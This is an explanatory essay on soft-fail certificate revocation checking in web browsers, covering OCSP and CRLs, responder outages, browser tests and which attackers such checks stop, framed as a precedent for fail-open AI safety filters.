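# Soft-fail certificate revocation checking as a precedent for fail-open safeguards

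## What is certificate revocation, and what is soft-fail?

Certificate revocation is the withdrawal of a website's certificate before its expiry date. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a website's name to a public key for a limited period, and web browsers use it to confirm that they have reached the right site. The organisation that issued a certificate can revoke it when something goes wrong, but revocation protects users only once their browsers learn of it. For years, browsers checked for revocation by querying an outside server while setting up the connection. If no answer came, they usually accepted the certificate, which engineers call soft-fail.

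Soft-fail is one case of a wider design choice. Any safeguard can break down or lose contact with the system it protects, and its designers have to decide what happens then. A safeguard is fail-open if the action it checks goes ahead when the safeguard cannot run, and fail-closed if the action stops. Developers face the same choice with AI safety filters, which are classifiers and moderation services that check an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Browser makers faced it much earlier and left a long public record.

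### What a certificate proves

Most websites now use HTTPS, an encrypted connection that depends on a pair of keys. The website keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. A browser can check that a server holds the private key matching a given public key, but it cannot tell from the keys alone whose server it is. It learns this from a certificate signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to issue and revoke certificates. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the website's name, for instance by having the applicant publish a code on the site. The certificate contains the name, the public key and the dates between which it is valid. Browsers come with a built-in set of trusted CAs and accept signatures that lead back to one of them.

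A certificate is therefore evidence of who held the key on the day of issue, and it becomes weaker evidence of who holds the key as time passes. It does not show that the site is honest. *Revocation doesn't work*, a 2011 post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, described the problem when certificates typically lasted a year or two. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules shared by a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, have capped new certificates at 200 days since March 2026. The cap falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029.

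Even 47 days is a long time if a thief has the private key. The certificate is public, so anyone who copies the key and can divert a user's traffic can pose as the site and pass all the browser's ordinary checks. Under the Forum's rules, a CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that its key was stolen. The same deadline applies to certificates issued wrongly, for example because the site's owner never authorised the request or the CA's check of who controlled the name turns out to be unreliable. For a longer list of causes, including misuse, inaccurate details and technical breaches of the rules, the CA should revoke within 24 hours and must do so within five days. Certificates valid for seven days or less are exempt.

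Many revocations involve no attacker. An owner may replace a certificate during routine maintenance and ask the CA to cancel the old one. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) calls these revocations administrative, and reports that hopes of separating them from the important ones had mostly gone unfulfilled. Since July 2023 the Forum has required a reason code for new entries on revocation lists, but the entry still has no code if the owner gives no reason when requesting revocation. The distinction matters because a browser that misses a revocation for a stolen key may connect its user to an impostor, whereas missing an administrative revocation exposes the user to very little.

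### One connection with an online check

When a user opens a bank's website, the server sends its certificate, and the browser checks the signature, the name and the dates. A revoked certificate still passes these checks, because revocation doesn't change the copies already in circulation. The browser needs newer information, which it can get from an address in the certificate. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines separate fields for such addresses. "CRL Distribution Points" gives the location of a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates that the CA has revoked. "Authority Information Access" can give the address of a responder, a server that answers queries about single certificates on the CA's behalf.

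The query to a responder follows the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which dates from 1999. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) sets out the current version. The browser sends the certificate's serial number and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the CA's name and public key. While it waits, it "suspends acceptance" of the certificate. Santesson and colleagues give high-value funds transfers and large stock trades as examples of use. In those cases a delay does little harm compared with a fraud, which is less true when a browser opens an ordinary web page.

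A definitive answer carries a signature from the CA or from a party the CA has authorised, and gives one of these statuses:

- "Revoked" means that the browser should reject the certificate.
- "Unknown" means that the responder has no information about the certificate, usually because it does not serve the CA in question. The browser may then try another source, such as a CRL.
- "Good" means, at a minimum, that the CA has not revoked any currently valid certificate with that serial number.

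Under the protocol, a "good" response does not even establish that the CA ever issued the certificate. For publicly trusted websites, the Forum has since prohibited responders from returning "good" for a serial number that the CA has never assigned, though CAs under certain technical constraints are exempt.

Before relying on a signed answer, the browser has to check that it concerns the right certificate, is recent enough, and has a valid signature from an authorized signer. The responder may instead send an error message, for example that it has an internal fault or that the browser should try later. Santesson and colleagues leave error messages unsigned, so a browser cannot distinguish a genuine error from one forged by somebody on the network, and they list false errors among the protocol's weaknesses. The browser may also receive no answer, in which case it cannot tell whether the responder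 is down, the local network blocked the request, or an attacker discarded it.

Despite the word "online" in the protocol's name, a signed answer usually describes a certificate's status at an earlier time. Each answer includes the time at which the status was known to be correct and normally a time by which newer information will be available. CAs can prepare answers in advance and reuse each one until it expires. The Forum's rules allow answers for website certificates to stay valid for eight hours to ten days. Ristić (2025) surveyed several popular CAs in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, and all of them used about seven days.

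This leaves a gap even when every part of the system works. If a CA signs a ten-day "good" answer on Monday morning and revokes the certificate that afternoon, the old answer remains technically valid until Thursday of the following week, and anyone who saved a copy can keep presenting it. Because the CA also has 24 hours to revoke the certificate, up to eleven days can pass between the first evidence of a stolen key and the expiry of the last "good" answer. OCSP has an optional defence, a random number that ties each answer to one query, but Ristić notes that CAs and browsers seldom support it.

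### Whole lists and single queries

CRLs came first, but they can be very long. A CRL covers all or a large section of a CA's revoked certificates, and the CA may not delete an entry until the certificate has expired. The list therefore grows with the number of certificates, their lifetimes and every mass revocation. A user may encounter certificates from many CAs in a day, so to give reasonable protection with CRLs, a browser would have to download many long lists daily, with almost all the entries about sites the user will never visit. According to Ristić, these downloads were too large for the slow connections of the early internet, and became too large again when people moved to mobile phones. OCSP replaced them with a short exchange about one certificate.

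OCSP gives users less privacy than CRLs do. Downloading a CRL reveals that the user has probably encountered some certificate from a particular CA, whereas an OCSP query identifies the certificate and so reveals to the CA which website the user is visiting. The queries are also unencrypted, so anyone watching the traffic to a few large CAs could match many internet addresses to the websites their users visit. Ristić notes that HTTPS connections usually disclose the site's name anyway, though a government would find it harder to collect the names that way. Stapling avoids the disclosure by having the website send a recent OCSP response with its certificate.

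Both methods give the browser a signed and dated statement from the CA, and both normally depend on the CA's servers being reachable. The CA/Browser Forum made CRLs compulsory and OCSP optional in March 2024. Engineers still maintain OCSP, and *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues) defines a slimmed-down form for very large services.

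### Soft-fail and hard-fail

When a browser tries to check whether a certificate has been revoked and cannot get an answer, it must still either load the page or refuse. ImperialViolet defines the two policies solely by what the browser does in this case. Soft-fail means accepting the certificate, and hard-fail means rejecting it.

| Result of the online check | Soft-fail | Hard-fail |
|---|---|---|
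| Signed answer: good | Accept | Accept |
| Signed answer: revoked | Reject | Reject |
| Error message | Accept | Reject |
| No answer | Accept | Reject |

If the browser has no other source to check, a signed "unknown" belongs with the errors, because the browser still has no status for the certificate. The table also shows that soft-fail differs from having no check, because a soft-fail browser refuses the connection when it receives a genuine "revoked" answer. Soft-fail differs from hard-fail only when the check itself fails.

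In March 2011, Langley tested the error case by writing a simple proxy, a program that relays a browser's traffic. The proxy let HTTPS connections through and answered every other request, including all revocation checks, with a server error. Internet Explorer 8 loaded the test site with no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 also loaded it, but dropped the mark it normally showed for sites whose owners had passed a fuller identity check. Chrome 12 on Windows showed the same small notice it used for pages that mix encrypted and unencrypted content, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it. The test, described on ImperialViolet, was informal and covered a handful of browser versions, but the result was much the same across Windows, Mac and Linux. Firefox offered hard-fail as an advanced setting.

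Soft-fail is a fail-open policy for certificate revocation checks, and hard-fail is a fail-closed one. Which policy is safer depends on whether wrongly blocking an action or wrongly permitting one does more harm.

### Two principles in conflict

Reliability engineers try to avoid single points of failure, which are components whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them. Hard-fail turns a CA's responder into such a component. If the responder goes down, a browser without a stored answer would refuse to open any site that uses that CA's certificates, even if the site itself is working. ImperialViolet cites this principle alongside more practical reasons for soft-fail, such as unreliable responders and hotel Wi-Fi networks that block the query.

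Soft-fail runs against an older principle of computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, including "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." By default nobody has access, and the system identifies the conditions under which it is allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder argued, first, that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is better for those to be closed than open. Second, a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse people who should have access, and their complaints soon reveal the fault, whereas a faulty mechanism that excludes people tends to let the wrong ones in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

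*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which does not let outsiders in and lets insiders out only in an emergency. A default therefore has to be judged against a particular action, in this case entering or leaving.

Certificates initially follow this principle, because a browser trusts no key until a CA has vouched for it. Revocation with a CRL then works by exclusion. The browser accepts any otherwise valid certificate that the list doesn't name, including one that the CA forgot to list or one that an intruder obtained without the CA's knowledge. With soft-fail, the browser accepts even a listed certificate if it can't obtain the list. The argument about mistakes applies here, because a user will notice at once if the browser wrongly refuses a bank's website, but will see an ordinary page if it wrongly accepts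 a revoked certificate. Hard-fail with OCSP would come closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because the browser would need a recent signed "good" response before proceeding, although that response may be based only on the certificate's absence from a list.

Their paper does not settle the matter in favour of hard-fail, however. They described the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and treated a violation as a reason to review a design carefully. They also counted "unauthorized denial of use", in which an intruder prevents legitimate users from reaching information, as a security violation. Under hard-fail, anyone able to disable a CA's responder could block users from many websites at once.

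The technical rules also left each browser's makers to decide what to do when a revocation check gets no answer. Santesson and colleagues suggest only that a browser that cannot reach the responder could fall back on CRLs, which may be just as unreachable. The CA/Browser Forum sets deadlines for CAs, but it only notes that those who rely on certificates should check for revocation, and does not require them to.

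## Why did browsers accept certificates they could not check?

Browser makers chose soft-fail mainly because failed checks were common and revoked certificates were rare. When a responder did not answer, the most likely cause was a fault somewhere between the browser and the CA, and the certificate was almost certainly still good. Under hard-fail, each of these faults would have stopped a website from opening.

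In *Handling OCSP check failures*, a 2010 post to a Mozilla security policy mailing list, Paul Tiemann argued that a browser should not treat a failed check as "good", but that treating it as "revoked" was worse, because CAs had revoked only a very small minority of certificates. People from several CAs were debating on the list whether Firefox should change its default. Tiemann was chief technology officer of the CA DigiCert and had looked after its OCSP responders for a few years, though he was giving his own opinions. His argument assumes that checks fail by accident, and soft-fail does much worse against an attacker who blocks the query on purpose.

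### Failures on the way to the responder

An OCSP query can fail in many ways even when the website is working perfectly. In Tiemann's list, the browser may fail to find the responder's address, or a routing fault or firewall may block the connection. The responder may refuse the connection, or accept it but respond too slowly because it is overloaded. The response may also be malformed, out of date or signed by the wrong party.

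Captive portals, the sign-in pages that hotels and similar places show users before letting them onto the internet, are harder to deal with. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) explains that a portal often puts its sign-in page on HTTPS while blocking traffic to every other site, including the CA's responder. A hard-fail browser could not open the sign-in page until it had checked the certificate, and could not check the certificate until the user had signed in. Better servers at the CA would not help, since the query never reaches them.

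Some company networks also block revocation checks. Tiemann gave the example of Microsoft's Exchange 2010 mail server, which on one version of Windows would not let an administrator assign it a certificate unless the responder returned a "good" status. Many organisations blocked outgoing web requests from their mail servers, so the check could not succeed. Tiemann thought the software should at least have let the administrator override a warning.

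A browser could do this too, by showing a warning that the user can dismiss. In *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*, a 2017 post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Nick Sullivan objected that showing warnings when nothing is wrong teaches people to click through warnings in general. Users on hotel and aeroplane networks would see such warnings often.

### One responder, many websites

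A responder outage affects far more people than a local network fault. Sullivan said that under hard-fail, "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage." He added that CAs specialise in trust and accountability and don't necessarily know how to run services that must never go down.

If browsers hard-fail, users can open a website only while both the site and its CA's responder are working. Suppose the site is up 99.95% of the time, which means about 4.4 hours of downtime a year, and the responder is up 99.5% of the time. If the two fail independently, users can open the site 0.9995 × 0.995, or about 99.45%, of the time, and yearly downtime rises to about 48 hours. Most of that downtime comes from the responder, which the site's owner cannot repair.

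The real effect would depend on how often browsers already had an answer stored. A returning visitor's browser could reuse an unexpired answer, so a short outage might not affect it, but a new visitor's browser would have no stored answer. The effect would be larger than in the example if the browser also had to check the CA's own certificates through another responder.

Hard-fail would also have given attackers a reason to cause outages. A denial-of-service attack floods a server with so much traffic that it stops responding to ordinary users. Tiemann warned that an attacker could amplify such an attack by targeting a responder, since flooding that one service would cut off all of a CA's customers at once. He asked whether every small CA should have to build a worldwide network big enough to absorb the flood. ImperialViolet made a similar point in 2014 and added that the CAs would have to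 pay for the extra capacity and might not be able to afford it. Under soft-fail, an attacker who only wants to take websites offline gains little by attacking a responder.

### Chrome's exception for strict HTTPS sites

For a time, Chrome hard-failed only for websites that used HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which lets a site tell browsers to connect to it only over HTTPS. Chrome refused to open an HSTS site if the revocation check failed. In *Revocation check failures for HSTS sites*, a post to an Internet Engineering Task Force mailing list, Langley (2011) announced that from Chrome 12 onwards a failed check would have the same effect on HSTS sites as on any other.

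Langley's reason was that several Google services already used HSTS or might soon. He called it "unacceptable that a failure of our CA's servers brings down those services." The owners of HSTS sites had asked browsers for stricter treatment, so hard-fail should have been most likely to work there. Unusually, Google both made the browser and would have suffered the outages, so it could weigh both sides of the choice directly, and it preferred to keep its services reachable.

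Some people had suggested solving the problem with stapling, in which the website delivers the OCSP response itself. Langley replied that the protocol of the time could carry only one response. Browsers needed more than one because most websites depended on a chain of certificates, in which a CA's root certificate authenticates an intermediate certificate and the intermediate authenticates the website's. Even with a better protocol, each response would take up one to two kilobytes. He estimated that the extra data would delay a dial-up user by about another second. It would also typically exceed the amount a server sends before waiting for the browser to acknowledge receipt, which adds another round trip across the network.

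### How reliable were the responders?

The case for soft-fail depends partly on how often responders failed. The internet services company Netcraft began monitoring about 40 of them in late November 2012, from 11 points in Europe and North America. Duncan (2013), in *Certificate revocation and the performance of OCSP*, reported large differences between CAs. Over four months, only a handful of connections to VeriSign's responder failed, while more than 6% of requests to one of StartCom's responders did. All three of GeoTrust's servers went down in a single event, for between 48 and 104 minutes. GlobalSign's responders were down for at least 45 minutes in total because of outages at Cloudflare, which delivered their responses. Netcraft counted an outage only when every monitoring point had at least one failed response within the same 15 minutes, so its outage figures leave out faults that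 affected a single region.

A larger study, *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, found that regional faults mattered a great deal. Chung, Lok and colleagues queried 536 responders every hour from 25 April to 4 September 2018. They tested up to 50 certificates for each responder, 14,634 in all, from Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. They counted a request as successful if the server returned the standard web code for success, even if the content was unusable.

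On average, 1.7% of requests failed. The paper also gives average failure rates by location, from 2.2% in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo. The overall average should not be lower than every location's average, so the figures must measure slightly different things, and it is safer to conclude only that a few requests in every hundred failed. Two responders failed every request from all six locations, and another 29 failed every request from at least one location. More than a third of the responders had at least one temporary outage, usually lasting a couple of hours.

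Some of these outages would have been serious under hard-fail. On 25 April, the responders of Comodo, then a large CA, failed for two hours when queried from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. Fourteen other responders that shared Comodo's systems also failed. Chung and colleagues combined this with a separate scan of the million most popular websites and estimated that users in those places could not have checked the certificates of about 163,000 domains. In August, a five-hour failure at DigiCert affected about 77,000 domains, but only for the test machine in Seoul. For most of the study, the machine in São Paulo could not check a certificate of the American bank Wells Fargo, because the responder returned "not found" errors there.

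Eight responders persistently sent malformed responses, including empty files, the single character "0" and pages of JavaScript. A hard-fail browser would have had to reject the certificate in these cases too.

These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user's check would have failed, because the hourly test weighted little-used and popular responders equally. Chung and colleagues also examined about 60 hours of logs from Akamai, a content delivery network (CDN), which stores copies of data on servers close to users. Akamai's servers had contacted only about 20 responders, and every recorded request succeeded. The logs are a small sample from well-connected machines, but they suggest that the busiest responders were more reliable than average. Even a popular responder could fail for hours, though, as the large Comodo outage shows.

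### How unreliability became permanent

Ristić traces the poor state of the responders to the slow adoption of OCSP after 1999. Internet Explorer did not use it by default until 2006, Firefox until 2008 and Apple until 2011. Because their responders received almost no traffic, CAs spent little on them. By the time browsers began sending many queries, failures and delays were frequent, so browser makers ignored network errors.

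Soft-fail then removed much of the pressure on CAs to improve their responders. Sullivan reports that some CAs had outages lasting several days without making any website unavailable. Because users gave little feedback, faulty responders could stay in service, and Cloudflare found many when it built a system to collect OCSP responses for its customers' sites. At one CA, some of the servers behind a shared address had begun to return "not found" to every request. About one request in six failed, and the CA did not know. Another CA's responses expired after an hour, with almost no overlap between one response and the next. Sullivan was promoting Cloudflare's alternative, but he gives technical details of each fault, and several of the faults resemble those Chung and colleagues found a year later.

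A careful operator could miss a fault as well. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, reported in *2020.06.08 Delegated OCSP Signer Expiration for Alternate Chains* (2020) that it had been answering queries about some of its intermediate certificates with responses signed with an expired certificate. It estimated that about 2.9% of the clients checking its intermediates received an unusable answer during the incident, and it counted 32 million affected requests over five days. Its security officers began to investigate on the fifth day, after somebody emailed them. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned of faults that go unnoticed in this way.

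Browser makers would not adopt hard-fail while responders were unreliable, and because browsers used soft-fail, CAs faced few complaints about that unreliability. Duncan concluded in 2013 that browser makers would find it hard to justify hard-fail until CAs had a strong record of performance and reliability.

### The delay before a page loads

Online checks took time even when they worked. ImperialViolet reported in 2012 that a successful OCSP check took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average. The gap between those figures means that a minority of checks were very slow. According to the same post, delay also discouraged websites from adopting HTTPS, at a time when many still sent their pages without encryption.

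CDNs later made the checks much faster. For *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, Zhu, Amann and Heidemann observed traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, for 56 days in the summer of 2015. The median check took about 20 milliseconds, and CDNs handled 94% of the queries. Fewer than one check in a thousand took five seconds or more, though the slowest took eight minutes. The university had an excellent connection, so people elsewhere probably waited longer. Mozilla's *CRLite*, a 2025 account of Firefox's replacement for online checks, reports a median delay of 100 milliseconds for connections that had to wait for an OCSP request.

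Delay is a drawback of every online check, including one that soft-fails, because the browser has to wait for an answer before giving up. A shorter time limit reduces the time the user spends looking at a blank page, but it also makes the browser abandon some checks that would have succeeded.

### Apple's slow responder, November 2020

This problem occurred on a large scale on Macs on 12 November 2020. When a user opens an application, macOS may query an Apple responder to check whether the developer's certificate has been revoked, using the same protocol as browsers. That day, Apple released a new version of macOS, and its responder failed for several hours. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) reports that many users could not open applications they used every day.

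Developers soon noticed that the trouble occurred only on computers connected to the internet. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), on Michael Tsai's blog, collected their reports. One developer, Jeff Johnson, found that a system process called trustd was trying to reach the responder. Because the check was soft-fail, applications opened normally and without delay once he blocked the connection with a firewall program.

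According to Daring Fireball's *macos trustd bug* (2020), Apple designed its software to handle a missing network connection gracefully, because people need to open applications offline, but the software did not properly handle a reachable server that failed to respond. A complete outage would therefore have done less harm than a slow or silent server. Soft-fail protects availability only if the software gives up quickly, so its designers have to treat a slow response as a failure.

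Apple responded a few days later, mainly to criticism of the check's effect on privacy. Pixel Envy's *In a Support Article, Apple Clarifies MacOS App Privacy Concerns* quotes Apple's promises for the following year, including a new encrypted protocol for the certificate check and strong protections against server failure. The current version of Apple's support page, *Safely open apps on your Mac*, describes a separate check for known malware as encrypted and resilient to server failures, but does not say the same of the certificate check.

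### GlobalSign's mistaken revocations, October 2016

A responder can also do damage by returning a wrong answer. In early October 2016, the CA GlobalSign revoked a cross-certificate as part of planned maintenance. A cross-certificate links two of a CA's roots so that more devices will accept the certificates it issues. The revocation appeared on GlobalSign's CRL on 7 October and caused no trouble for almost a week.

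On 13 October, GlobalSign added the same revocation to its OCSP system. GlobalSign later said that the responder's third-party software had treated this as an instruction to mark the intermediate certificates as bad too, as quoted in Dark Reading's *thousands of secure websites dubbed insecure due to cert error* (2016). In an earlier email to customers, which a user reposted in LowEndTalk's *OCSP Revocation errors with Globalsign*, the company had blamed some browsers for drawing the wrong conclusion. *GlobalSign TLS certificate revocation errors*, by Fastly, a CDN whose customers used the certificates, agrees with the later explanation and traces the fault to inaccurate answers from the responder.

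Browsers that received these answers refused to open legitimate websites. On the day of the fault, Mathews (2016) warned other network operators in *GlobalSign SSL certificate incorrectly showing "revoked"* that users could not bypass the error in most browsers, which put the affected sites "effectively offline." He believed that the fault affected every connection to sites with GlobalSign certificates. But Fastly saw no notable fall in traffic and concluded that only a small number of users had received wrong answers. Chrome generally made no online checks by then. GlobalSign told Dark Reading that it could not say how many websites had been affected.

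GlobalSign corrected its responder, but the wrong answers were valid for four days, and CDNs and users' computers had already stored them. Most people did not know how to delete a stored answer, and GlobalSign's instructions did not always work. Fastly offered its customers new certificates from an unaffected intermediate, so the stored answers did not apply to them. Storing answers helps users through a short outage, but here it prolonged the mistake.

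Soft-fail did not prevent this incident, because the browsers had received a signed "revoked" answer. The incident is therefore weak evidence for soft-fail over hard-fail, and better evidence that any online check makes websites depend on the CA's day-to-day operations.

### Could browsers have demanded better responders?

Supporters of stricter checking argued that responder failures were largely avoidable. In the 2010 discussion on Mozilla's list, Eddy Nigg of StartCom pointed out that an attacker with a revoked certificate could defeat Firefox's check by blocking access to the responder. Robin Alden agreed and wrote that treating a failed check as a successful one "is not a feature, it's a vulnerability." When Tiemann listed the ways a check could fail, Nigg answered that CAs ran critical infrastructure and that most of those failures should not happen. He made an exception for routing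 faults between the browser and the responder.

Later measurements support Nigg on what was technically possible. In Netcraft's ranking for March 2013, the ten most reliable responders failed on between 0.003% and 0.027% of requests. At the tenth responder's failure rate, hard-fail would have added about 2.4 hours to the yearly downtime of the site in the earlier example, instead of about 44. Two of the ten responders belonged to Nigg's company, StartCom. It had some of the worst results in Netcraft's study, but had largely fixed the problem by moving its responders to Akamai's content delivery network only a few weeks before the ranking.

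Browser makers contributed to the problem too. Firefox sent its OCSP queries as POST requests, which, according to Tiemann, prevented CAs from using CDNs. He asked Mozilla to use GET requests, whose answers a CDN can store and reuse. He also proposed that Firefox keep its stored answers after a restart and try the CRL before reporting a failure. Viktor Varga of the CA Netlock suggested putting several responder and CRL addresses in each certificate, so that the browser could try them in turn.

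The two sides disagreed less than their opening positions suggested. Tiemann objected to having to choose between silently accepting the certificate and showing an error page that users could not bypass. He wanted a separate warning for certificates of unknown status, shown only after every source of revocation information had failed, and Nigg thought this worth considering. Neither Firefox's default nor its hard-fail setting provided such a warning.

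Reliability at this scale would have been expensive. Shortly before Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service in 2025, its CDN was receiving about 137,000 OCSP requests a second, about 18,000 of which reached the CA's own servers, according to figures the security researcher Scott Helme obtained from Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt issues free certificates and relies on donations and sponsorship. It served this traffic under soft-fail, when an outage had few consequences, but hard-fail would have required it to do so without interruption, and probably while under attack.

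Browser makers could have set a date for hard-fail and required CAs to meet a reliability target first. They would have needed to act together, because a browser that switched alone would have shown errors on sites that still opened in its competitors. CAs could have avoided most of the outages that Netcraft and Chung and colleagues recorded if they had matched the best responders of 2013. Captive portals would have remained a problem, because even a perfectly reliable CA could not answer a query that the network blocked. A browser could have made an exception for networks that looked like captive portals, but an attacker could have set up a fake Wi-Fi network that looked like one.

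## Which attackers does a soft-fail check stop?

A soft-fail check stops an attacker who presents a revoked certificate but cannot keep the CA's answer from reaching the browser. Few attackers who target websites fit that description, because a stolen certificate is useful only to someone who can intercept traffic between a user and the site, and who can often block the check too. In his April 2014 post on ImperialViolet, Langley considered where an attacker might intercept traffic and concluded that soft-fail checking was "completely useless."

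### Near the user, or in control of a country's links

Langley wrote that the attacker is usually close to the user. The attacker may run a fake Wi-Fi access point or work at the user's internet provider, so all the user's traffic, including the query to the responder, passes through equipment the attacker controls. The attacker connects the user to an impostor site, presents the stolen certificate and discards the query. A soft-fail browser then accepts the certificate.

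A government can also block revocation checks from further away. Langley's example was Syria trying to intercept connections to Facebook, which it could do because it controlled the cables into and out of the country. A CDN server inside the country might be able to answer the revocation query without using those cables, but a government could presumably order domestic providers to block it.

In 2014, on-path attackers also had an easier method. They could keep the user on an unencrypted connection, so the browser never requested a certificate. According to ImperialViolet, this worked against most sites.

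Further from the user, the query and the connection to the website eventually take different routes. In February 2012, a member of an Electronic Frontier Foundation mailing list argued that OCSP would still work unless the attacker controlled the user's own gateway. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, replied that it was hard to imagine an attacker who could intercept either the query or the connection but not both. The user's provider handles both. Beyond the provider, they may travel over different backbones, the large networks that link providers, but a backbone company can attract the query too by announcing false routes. The attacker loses access to the query only on a smaller network in front of the website.

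### Near the website, or redirecting its name

In 2011, Langley wrote on ImperialViolet that he thought revocation worked against an attacker near the website. Such an attacker can target every visitor because all the site's traffic passes through that point, but probably cannot intercept traffic to the CA, so visitors' browsers would receive a firm "revoked" answer. An attacker near the user can defeat the check but reaches far fewer people. On this account, soft-fail checking would provide a substantial benefit by stopping the broader attack.

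Langley later withdrew most of that concession. In February 2012 he still wrote on ImperialViolet that checks could be effective against an attacker near the server, but added that this attacker could get new certificates from many CAs. In a 2014 post on the same blog, he explained that an attacker who receives the site's traffic can pass a CA's test of who controls the name and get a certificate for a key of their own. Revoking the stolen certificate then doesn't stop the attacker. If the site's owner discovers the new certificate and persuades the CA to revoke it, the attacker can apply to another CA. Langley thought this could go on for weeks.

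This argument counts against revocation in general rather than soft-fail in particular. Nobody will revoke the new certificate until somebody discovers it, so a hard-fail browser would also receive a signed "good" answer and accept it.

An attacker can reach much the same position without going near the website's servers. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a website's name into its server's numerical address, and the registrar, the company that manages the name for its owner, can change that address. An attacker who tricks the registrar into changing it receives visitors from all over the world. Revocation queries still reach the CA's responder, because it has a different name. But the CA's test for a new certificate follows the false address, so the attacker can pass it.

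An attacker in either position can also keep using the revoked certificate for some days by sending a saved "good" response with it. Langley expected owners to notice and reverse most DNS hijackings before such a response expired.

| Attacker's position | Can the attacker block the check? | What a soft-fail check achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Near the user | Yes | Nothing |
| In control of a country's links | Yes, in nearly all cases | Nothing |
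| Near the website | Probably not | Stops the revoked certificate once any saved response expires, but not a new certificate |
| Redirecting the site's name through its registrar | Probably not | The same |

### What users saw when the check failed

Langley's 2011 proxy test on ImperialViolet simulated an attacker near the user by making every revocation check return an error. For the Internet Explorer test, he chose a site he had not visited before, so Windows would have no stored answer, and monitored the network to make sure no check bypassed the proxy. Soon afterwards, the security research team SpiderLabs published a similar comparison, now available as LevelBlue's *Defective By Design?*.

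| Browser | Failed check in the ImperialViolet test | Failed check in the LevelBlue test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Version 8: no sign | Versions 7 to 9: no sign |
| Firefox | Version 3.6 on Windows: identity mark removed | Version 4: identity mark removed |
| Safari | On a Mac: no sign | Version 5: identity mark removed |
| Chrome | Version 12 on Windows and Mac: small notice; on Linux: no sign | Version 10: similar notice, in test releases only |
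| Opera | Not tested | Version 11: encryption indicator removed |

A page that lost the mark showing its owner had passed a fuller identity check looked like any other secure site. The two tests gave different results for Safari, possibly because Langley overlooked the missing mark, as he had in Firefox until a reader pointed it out.

Opera went furthest by loading the page but no longer showing the connection as encrypted, so an attacker who blocked the check gained little more than they would have by keeping the user on an unencrypted connection. SpiderLabs suggested that other browsers do the same. According to its tables, Chrome and Safari by default checked only the sites that qualified for the identity mark, so they did not check most sites.

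The Mozilla bug report *OCSP bypass with tryLater in responseStatus* relays a 2009 finding by the researcher Moxie Marlinspike. Almost all the software he tested accepted a certificate after an unsigned OCSP error, which an on-path attacker could forge. A Mozilla developer later replied that anyone able to forge the error could also block the real response. Rejecting certificates after an error would therefore achieve little as long as browsers accepted them when no response arrived. The developer concluded that checking "only works if we are strict by default."

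In their 2014 paper *Papers, Please. . . X.509 Certificate Revocation in Practice*, Koschuch and Wagner tested how browsers behave when a firewall blocks the responder. They opened one site with a valid certificate and another with a revoked one, first normally and then with the responder blocked. Firefox 28 on Windows refused the revoked site in the first run and opened it without warning in the second, as did Firefox 26 and Opera 12.16 on Ubuntu. Internet Explorer 8 and 11 and Opera 20 refused the revoked site in both runs, and Safari 5.1.7 asked the user what to do both times. Chrome 34 opened the site in both runs on Windows 7 and Ubuntu, but refused it in both on Windows XP.

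In Koschuch and Wagner's tests, every browser still opened the valid site when the firewall blocked its responder. The results therefore do not show hard-fail, although Koschuch and Wagner concluded that some browsers blocked a site because they could not reach its responder. The browsers that refused the revoked site must have learned of the revocation in another way. They may have stored the answer from the first run or used a CRL, since the firewall blocked only OCSP. According to Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, Internet Explorer and Opera were the only major browsers that behaved correctly whether a CA had published a revocation only by CRL or only by OCSP. An attacker near the user would block the CRL as well, so the refusals in Koschuch and Wagner's tests are weak evidence of protection against a real attack.

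### The completion rate that matters

Under soft-fail, an online check stops an attack only if the browser receives the answer. Suppose that the CA has revoked the certificate and its answer is up to date. Then

P(attack stopped) = P(check completes | attack)

where the vertical bar means "given". This is different from the ordinary completion rate, which covers all connections:

P(check completes) = P(check completes | attack) × P(attack) + P(check completes | no attack) × P(no attack)

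Attacks are so rare that ordinary checks make up almost all of the total. A CA could improve its responder until nearly every ordinary check completed, but this would not stop any more of the attackers who block the query. In a 2012 post on ImperialViolet, Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash," which may work 99% of the time but fails in every crash.

Suppose browsers make a million connections and check revocation once for each. Ten of the connections are attacks that use revoked certificates. The other 999,990 are to genuine sites with good certificates, and 1% of their checks fail by accident.

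| Invented example | Soft-fail | Hard-fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped if all ten attackers block the check | 0 | 10 |
| Attacks stopped if none of them blocks it | About 9.9 on average | 10 |
| Good connections refused | 0 | About 10,000 |

The ordinary completion rate is 98.999% if all ten attackers block the check, and 99.000% if none do and their checks fail by accident as often as anyone else's. Someone monitoring only this rate could hardly tell whether soft-fail was stopping none of the attacks or nearly all of them.

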